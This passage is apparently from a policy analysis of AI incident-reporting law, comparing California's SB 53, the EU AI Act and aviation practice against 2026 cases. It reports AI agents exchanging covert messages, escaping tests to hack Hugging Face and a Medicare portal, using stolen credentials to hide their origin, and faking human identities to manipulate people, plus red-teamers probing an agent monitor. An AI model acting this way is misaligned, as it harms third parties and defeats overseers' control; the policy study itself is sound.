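Disclosure can also help a company shape the rules that will later bind it, because a company that already discloses under its own rules is in a good position to argue that the law should resemble them. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in mid-September OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the German wiki story, and revealed six more incidents at the same time. OpenAI had also sent the EU a serious incident report that, in Hennis's view, it may not have been required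 to send.

If only one developer publishes its incidents, its models look more dangerous than those of a rival that says nothing. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public blames even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would reduce both problems. That may be why OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome one, though companies often support a law in general and then fight over the details.

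So the second premise, that companies seldom report incidents they aren't required to report, is still too strong. But companies have the least financial reason to disclose an incident when nobody else knows about it.

### What whistleblower laws add

Employees can raise the chance of discovery for incidents that outsiders can't see. In the example above, when that chance rises from 10% to 50%, the loss of trust needed to make disclosure worthwhile falls from $44 million to $4 million. No realistic change to SB 53's fine would lower it as much.

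SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for speaking up or use contracts to stop them. These employees may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company.

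The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. When agents at OpenAI exchanged messages without permission in late May, the company probably had no duty to report the messages, so keeping quiet broke no rule. To be protected, an employee who saw them would have had to argue that a few odd messages pointed to a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

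Whistleblower laws elsewhere have a similar weakness. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a channel for these reports, but an incident that falls outside the Act is not a breach. Most general whistleblower laws likewise protect people who report lawbreaking. Where the law does not require an incident to be reported, an employee who reports it is also likely to have less protection.

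Some insiders go to the press, although SB 53 does not protect employees who do. Reuters, for example, cited four unnamed people who described resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation.

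## What happens to information after an incident

After an incident, the developer holds most of the information about it, including its systems' logs, its staff's findings and often the model itself. A regulator may need this information to intervene, another agency may need it to deal with the harm, and other developers may need it because their models could behave in the same way. In most of these cases, the law allows whoever holds the information to share it but doesn't require them to.

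### From the company's logs to a regulator

Most of the detail about an incident stays inside the company. OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack included about 1.2 million entries from the main message board its agents used, which METR sorted into more than 70,000 messages and files. If SB 53, California's AI law, had required OpenAI to report the attack, a few lines would have been enough, and OpenAI could have chosen whether to send later findings.

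No official could read a million entries, so somebody has to summarise them. Under these laws the developer writes the summary, often before it understands what happened.

The EU expects more, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires the report to cover possible corrective measures as well as the incident. Companies that signed the code of practice must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and keep their records for at least five years. But the company still does the analysis, and the AI Office sees the underlying logs only if it asks for them.

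### What officials may do with a report

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report it gets from a developer, according to the text on the legal website CounselStack. The office or the attorney general "may transmit" a report to other state bodies or the federal government, but doesn't have to. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. The list of recipients does not include other developers. Journalists can't get a report through the state's public records law, because the act exempts it.

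From 2027 the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if the office reviews one or two incidents in a year, it will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing which companies were involved. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it reviews an incident just after one report, the incident may not appear in the next for almost a year, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

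California could also stop receiving reports of some incidents. The office can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with SB 53, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to go to California. Congress has passed no such law so far.

In the EU, Article 55(3) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to what a provider reports to the AI Office. Officials have to protect trade secrets, security interests and investigations. They may still exchange information with national authorities and issue warnings, and they may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if this is necessary and a confidentiality agreement is in place. If OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Medicare break-in in August, the office could have warned Australia under such an agreement,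 but it would not have been required to.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Other agencies | The state may pass reports on | The Commission and national authorities may exchange information |
| Foreign governments | Not on the list of recipients | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
| Other developers | No provision | Officials may issue warnings |
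| The public | No access to reports. Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | People can request Commission documents, but it can refuse to protect security, business interests or investigations. No regular summary |
| Independent investigation | Not required | Not required, though the Commission can evaluate a model |

GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation and that developers don't have to share lessons routinely across the industry. The wording of the AI Act supports both points, and both are also true of SB 53. Large developers in California have to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to bring in anyone from outside. The EU has more power to investigate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do it, either to check compliance when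 a company's documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk. It doesn't have to do this after a serious incident.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

No law required an independent inquiry, so outsiders could examine the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed on those terms with OpenAI on 29 July.

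The investigators had good access, and it improved as they worked. They first planned to spend two days at OpenAI with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted gaps in early versions of their report, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Together, the transcripts covered the vast majority of agents that had used the main message board and included the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

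They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to know what to ask for. They also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of it to AI agents, whose judgement METR describes as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven days, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator powers over the internal server that day. The investigators' remit did not include checking this claim. The period ends on 13 July because Hugging Face cut the agents off that day.

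These limits are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but they excluded the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, the Medicare break-in eight days before the period began, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The agreed questions narrowed the inquiry more than the dates did. Six of the seven covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the hacking test contributed to the misbehaviour. Within the 18 days, OpenAI decided to keep the test running after an alert, and to resume it after finding the compromised server. But Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew.

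| What a full inquiry would ask | Did METR and Redwood examine it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did they reason? | Yes |
| Did the test encourage the misbehaviour? | Yes |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | No |
| Was it part of a wider pattern? | No |
| Would the agents have done worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Did they use the message board to attack anyone else? | No |
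| How well did the safeguards work, and how far did the intrusion spread? | No |
| What did managers know, and did they act on it? | No |
| Will OpenAI's fixes work? | No |

OpenAI covered some of what was missing in its own 37-page report. It also asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before it came out, and confirming it was not part of their job. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

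Because the agreed terms left out the wider pattern, OpenAI did not have to tell the investigators about the Medicare break-in, even though its security team already knew about it when they arrived for their last visit.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the United States, chooses its own questions, can compel companies to hand over documents, and publishes its findings whether or not the airline agrees. By contrast, METR and Redwood had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report, apart from an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property.

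Investigators who need a company's invitation also have a reason to be less critical of it. METR acknowledges in a footnote that its team was conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A public body with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this. Even so, the public learned far more from the investigators' 91 pages than it would have from a confidential filing under SB 53.

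### Voluntary channels

Some developers exchange safety information privately, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in 2025 that covers three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, attempts by outsiders to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous abilities, such as hacking or acting without human help.

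Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide for themselves what to share. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) among the things they have shared. So the complaint's third premise, that companies don't pass on what they learn, is wrong if it means they share nothing.

But the Forum's director told Congress in June that it had only six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft (Meserole, 2026). That leaves out xAI, every Chinese developer, and victims such as Hugging Face. The agreement also doesn't clearly cover everything other developers would want to know about an agent's escape. A member could describe the escape as a flaw in its safeguards or as evidence of a dangerous ability, but none of the three categories clearly covers how staff missed the warning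 signs. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told other members about its agents' messages before the attack.

Companies' own policies are uneven too. In Future of Life Institute's November survey, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI described formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation. The survey found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

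Banks, hospitals and other industries have long used information sharing and analysis centres, where companies warn each other about attackers and software flaws. The sender can label each warning to show who may see it, from named recipients only to the whole public. Sharing is generally voluntary. In July 2026 the White House announced a group with a similar purpose for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). AI developers and essential services are to use it to share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems find. Members could warn each other about a flaw like the one OpenAI's agents abused in JFrog's software without mentioning that the agents had used it to escape.

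On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the companies promised:

- internal controls, including some to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways;
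- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the other three.

News of an incident could therefore reach the auditor and the board and go no further. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could compare incidents at those meetings. But *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), which describes the accord in detail, includes no promise by the companies to share incidents with each other or report them to the government. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". That will be difficult if they don't have to tell each other what has gone wrong.

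The White House has a separate framework for vetting models before release. It contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the framework is secret. Officials showed companies the final text in August but did not let them photograph it. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The channel would connect two governments, and each would first have to hear about an incident from a company or a victim.

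### Which reasons for secrecy hold up

**Trade secrets.** Incident records can reveal how a company trained a model or how much computing power it used. A rival could profit from this information, but a regulator would use it only for its own work, and California and the EU already require officials to handle it carefully. Trade secrets are therefore a reason to cut passages from a public report, but not to keep the incident from an authority. OpenAI's arrangement with METR worked roughly this way, since the investigators saw more than they could publish. The most useful lessons often don't depend on the secret parts. Other developers could learn from hearing that supposedly isolated agents had left each other messages on a shared server, without knowing how OpenAI had trained them.

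**Security.** Attackers can use a flaw that is published before it is fixed, so security researchers usually wait for the fix. That risk justifies a delay in telling the public, but it is also a reason to tell the owner of a vulnerable system quickly, which OpenAI failed to do with the Medicare portal.

Some incidents reveal an attack that others could copy. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets weapons instructions out of several companies' models, and nobody yet knows how to block it. Publishing the prompt would be reckless, perhaps for years. But other developers need it to build a defence, and a government may need to know that it exists. This danger justifies telling fewer people than any other reason for secrecy does, but it doesn't justify telling no one.

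Competition law bars rivals from coordinating on matters such as prices or output. This limits what AI developers can discuss among themselves, since a meeting about a dangerous model could lead them to agree on when to release the next one. The law doesn't stop a company from reporting to a regulator, and a company that publishes its findings openly runs little risk.

Antitrust law limits information sharing less than companies sometimes suggest, even between rivals. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and Congress created an exemption for them in 2015. It is less clear whether the exemption covers information about a developer's own misbehaving model, where there may be no outside attacker. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment with a new antitrust exemption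 involving AI. Regulators could still act against companies that used the exemption in bad faith.

The hardest objection to answer is that fear of lawsuits may keep engineers from writing frank accounts of incidents, so that nobody can learn from them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggests a safe harbour against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

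Plane crash investigations show that investigators can protect candour and still publish the lessons. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. People who sue for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, but airlines and manufacturers can read the findings and change their planes and procedures. Under a similar rule for AI, someone injured by a chatbot could still ask a court for the original conversation logs, if the developer had kept them.

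## Whether missing reports explain why governments are surprised

The complaint's fourth premise is that AI incidents surprise governments and the public because nobody had to report them or pass the reports on. *Surprise* here means that an official or the public learns of an event or a capability later than the developer, and too late to prepare for it. OpenAI worked out its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. The news startled people, but it hardly counts as surprise in this sense, because OpenAI had known for only a day.

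Officials can be late to learn of an event, such as a break-in, or of a capability, such as a model's skill at hacking or AI research. Incident reports cover events, but a capability can grow inside a company for months without anything going wrong, which leaves no incident to report.

### Officials who heard late

The premise fits several of the 2026 incidents. The public learned about the German wiki from researchers and Reuters, and Australia's government learned about the Medicare break-in from an email that OpenAI sent a month after documenting it. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and sent Sam Altman 16 questions (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley said that Altman declined to appear at a hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president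 told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

GovAI infers that current reporting rules have important gaps, because several jurisdictions already had such rules and the public still found out in other ways. The inference is reasonable, but gaps in the rules explain only part of the delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about 54 of the 83 days before it emailed Australia, so a duty to report the break-in as soon as it was discovered could have shortened the delay by at most about 29 days. Services Australia could then have checked the flaw in August instead of September.

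A case from June shows that officials can act quickly when information reaches them. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tipped off the US government about a jailbreak of Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic shut down access to them within about a week of their release. The tip changed what the government did, whether or not the response was sensible. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would not normally count as an incident under the laws in California or the EU.

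### Faster research at Anthropic

In November the public learned of a change in capabilities that no incident had revealed. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. AI that helps to build its successor leaves governments less time to prepare for each new model.

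The estimate is rough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main benchmark result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. News reports had less room for this uncertainty, and AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

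Outsiders could not easily have worked this out. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen steady progress except for a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The unreleased models' scores made that interpretation much harder to defend.

Anthropic had already written in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

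METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires it to treat progress as dramatically accelerated once it observes or expects a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

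So Anthropic's staff had an estimate of nearly two in August, but the public did not get METR's figure until 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought from reading it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also called the assessment a much bigger reason to revise one's view of AI risk than the Hugging Face attack. That week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a filing that securities law required for its planned stock-market listing. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

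### Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could describe what kind of evidence was missing and where it mattered, but readers still had to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

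On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that having a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

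Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's reason for not publishing is serious and not only commercial, because instructions for faster AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. But METR's staff read the material without giving it to rivals, and a few officials could do the same. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents earlier in the year, according to its *Updates*, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A government that wants the evidence may have to demand it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

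### Duties to tell governments about unreleased models

No incident-reporting law would have produced METR's findings, because faster research is not an incident. Some other duties cover, or until recently covered, models that a company has not released.

| Duty | When the company must report | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
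| EU AI Act and its code of practice | On request, and under the code when a model goes on the market | Technical documentation, including test results, and a safety report on each model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | While training a very large model, or planning to | Training plans, protection of the model's weights and results of safety tests |

Large frontier developers send their SB 53 summaries to Cal OES through the same online portal as incident reports, and the summaries are confidential, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. These summaries are the closest thing in force to regular reporting on unreleased models. Anthropic's August report had a section on the risks of automated research, so a summary of it may have reached the state. But a summary can omit what matters most. If Anthropic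 had repeated its public wording, state officials would have read that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and would have had no reason to think it was close to doing so.

The EU's documentation duties are more detailed but mostly take effect later. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested a general-purpose model, and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that signed the code of practice also send the office a safety report by the time they release a model. A model that stays inside the company may fall under the Act's exemption for research. Even complete documentation of one model may not show how fast the company is producing the next.

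The United States once had a broader reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement applied from training onward, so it didn't depend on a release or on any harm. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

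Trump's order on AI, signed three days later, did not replace that reporting duty. Federal officials have since relied on voluntary agreements to test models and, more recently, on the White House's secret framework for vetting them before release. Biden's order would probably have required Anthropic to tell the government that its unreleased models existed and how they did in safety tests. It did not require companies to report how much AI was speeding up research. Still, if federal officials know little about unreleased models, that is partly because the government ended the requirement to report on them.

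### Information that governments had and did not use

Officials had heard the general point about faster research well before November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown in September because of the speed of progress. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, a former OpenAI forecaster testified that AI was already writing almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both planned to automate the research itself (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Mowshowitz found it odd that METR's results surprised so many people, including METR's own staff, when insiders had been saying much the same thing in public. A senator who was surprised in November had already been warned, though METR's numbers were far more precise than anything presented at the hearing.

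Better data would not have removed the uncertainty either. Anthropic's staff had all the evidence and still disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. An official with the same evidence would have had to plan for a pace anywhere from 30% faster to three times as fast.

Forecasting is hard even for specialists. In January, Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had just measured a new model at about 12 hours, though the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*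 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but the January guess no longer looks far off.

Governments can also learn by testing models themselves. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. Testers can also find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In 2026, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An unexploited vulnerability of this kind is not an incident under any of these laws.

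### How much surprise each kind of report could remove

The fourth premise is partly right about incidents and mostly wrong about capabilities. A reporting duty can shorten only the time between a developer noticing an incident and telling someone.

| What people learned late | What a duty to report incidents could have changed | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|
| The Medicare break-in | Up to 29 of the 83 days before Australia was told | Earlier detection, and officials who recognised the problem |
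| The German wiki | Reportedly some weeks | Earlier detection |
| OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack | Almost nothing after 20 July. A duty covering near misses might have produced a warning by early July | Staff who understood the earlier alerts |
| Faster research at Anthropic | Nothing | Regular reports based on internal data |

Regular reports on capabilities could have at least partly addressed the problem in the last row. They would need to cover unreleased models, the company's own estimate of how fast it is progressing, and how uncertain that estimate is. They would also need to be frequent, because if progress has doubled in speed, a three-month-old report misses what used to be six months of progress.

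Someone outside the company would also have to check the reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR then found that the next report, in August, understated the acceleration. Anthropic had invited this scrutiny, and a developer that allows no outside review could make larger errors without anyone noticing.

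Such reports would be better at showing how capable models are than how dangerous they are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on existing tests. A government could therefore receive an honest report every quarter and still be surprised by what a model does.

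## Proposed changes to reporting law, tested on the 2026 cases

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommended seven changes to the reporting rules of the EU and the American states. It said legislators should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also said they should require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and that specified records be kept. Finally, it recommended trying safe harbours for companies that report early, and making developers fix their failures and share the lessons.

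Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already proposed some of these ideas to the U.S. House of Representatives in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026). The bill would require developers of the most capable models to report listed events to the Commerce Department within seven days, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran's office wrote that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". The bill is not law, but it shows how some of GovAI's recommendations might look as legal text.

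### What aviation does, and where the comparison fails

Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need separate reporting systems for learning and accountability, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. Dixon and Frase would combine three channels under one set of minimum standards: mandatory reports of specified incidents, voluntary reports of anything else, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The third channel would have helped the moderator of the German wiki, who had no obvious official to tell.

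American aviation already works much like this. After an accident or certain serious incidents, the airline must immediately notify the crash investigators at the NTSB. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude without hitting anything can instead send a confidential report to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. If the pilot files within ten days and the error was neither deliberate nor criminal, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, even if it learns of the error some other way. NASA does not protect reports of accidents or crimes and forwards them to the authorities.

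Reporting is also more complete because the channels overlap. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, dispatchers and technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed.

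*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed an AI version. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate companies, would take NASA's role, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. A company that let other contributors see a redacted version of its report could get earlier or fuller access to their reports.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts only about five frontier laboratories. Anyone who read an anonymised report of agents attacking a site for sharing AI models would know the developer was OpenAI. Pilots mainly want to keep their licences, which the regulator can promise them, whereas AI developers also fear lawsuits from strangers. A pilot's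 account can be checked against radar records and controllers' accounts, but often only the developer has a record of what its agent did. Aircraft fly for decades, so a crash investigation can take more than a year and still be useful, but an AI developer may have replaced the model several times before an investigation that long is finished.

### Near misses

A duty to report near misses would cover events such as the June takeover of OpenAI's internal software server, which harmed nobody outside the company. But a near miss is hard to define without including every case in which a safeguard worked.

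Moran's bill would require a developer to report an event if serious harm was reasonably likely and did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. Under this clause, the developer would have nothing to report if a firewall stopped an agent from reaching a stranger's server, but would have to report an agent that reached the server and failed only because, by luck, the stolen password had expired. The June takeover also involved some luck, since OpenAI's responders found it after the server had stopped working.

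Critics of broad reporting expect trivial reports to overwhelm officials. Their concern applies to another part of the same bill, which makes even minor attempts by a covered model to evade oversight or get round safeguards reportable. If one in a million of the old runs that OpenAI reviewed contained such an attempt, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Sidhu and colleagues observe that companies already struggle with the volume of alerts from their own monitoring.

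Regulators could handle this by asking developers to report promptly when an agent gets out of its permitted environment or deceives staff, and to send regular counts and examples of lesser attempts. An attack involving hundreds of agents would count as one event. On that basis, the number of reports looks manageable. OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control, according to California's complaint, while NASA's aviation scheme has received an average of about 40,000 reports a year since 1975.

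Sorting the reports would be harder than receiving them. OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' messages in May but did not realise how much they mattered. An official who knew less about the system could easily make the same mistake.

### Training, evaluation and internal use

The EU's exemption for research and the injury requirements in California's SB 53 leave many escapes from internal tests unreported. GovAI's second recommendation would cover these escapes by requiring a developer to report a break-in whether its agent was working for a customer, taking a test or still in training.

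Companies might test less if they had to report what their tests found. A developer that looks for dangerous behaviour is more likely to find some, and if each discovery brings in officials and lawyers, it may choose gentler tests. That would leave everyone less safe, so the law needs some exemption for tests that work as intended.

Moran's bill exempts evasive behaviour only if it meets three conditions: its sole cause was a test designed to elicit such behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI could argue that it designed its hacking test to elicit "unauthorized access", but it did not design the test to elicit an attack on a real company or secret messages between agents.

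The third condition creates a different problem. Companies run safety tests mostly to predict how a model will behave in use, so a developer could rarely say that a worrying result indicated nothing about that behavior. Read strictly, the bill would require developers to report nearly every test that found deception, which people who run such tests worry about.

A simpler rule would exempt behaviour that a test was designed to elicit and that stayed inside the test environment. The developer would have to report any behaviour that reached systems or people outside it. This would cover the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models without making a routine deception test reportable. Legislators could also require developers to run the tests, so that a company could not avoid reportable findings by not testing.

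### Independent investigation

OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research study its agents' behaviour, but the terms did not cover what managers knew or whether the company's fixes would work. GovAI proposes compulsory independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Dixon and Frase propose a permanent agency that would look for root causes and recommend changes.

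Such an agency would compete for staff with the companies it investigated, and few people outside those companies have worked on the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a proposed requirement to assess models before release would be only as effective as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, allows. It adds that, with so few developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

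The same reasoning supports creating a public investigator. Three outsiders learned a lot about the Hugging Face attack in six days on OpenAI's premises, so a small permanent team with a legal right to records could do useful work. It could publish early findings within weeks and a full account later.

Private auditors are a weaker substitute. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These auditors may catch problems that staff have missed. But a company can usually replace an auditor it dislikes, and auditors ordinarily check procedures rather than reconstruct specific events, such as what went wrong during one week in July.

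### Tracing agents and keeping records

Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents on 13 July but did not learn until 20 July that they were probably OpenAI's. Developers could shorten such delays by keeping a register of the internet addresses their agents use. The law could also require developers to search their logs and answer within a day or two when a victim asks whether their agents were responsible.

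An escaped agent can hide its origin by working through someone else's account or machine, and OpenAI's agents did use other people's exposed credentials. A register of addresses would fail in such cases. A duty to search would still work if the developer's logs recorded what the agent did, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not be good enough to trace incidents.

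Developers also can't search logs they no longer have. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in about 54 days after it happened. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have found the break-in, and Australia might never have heard of it. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify what developers must keep.

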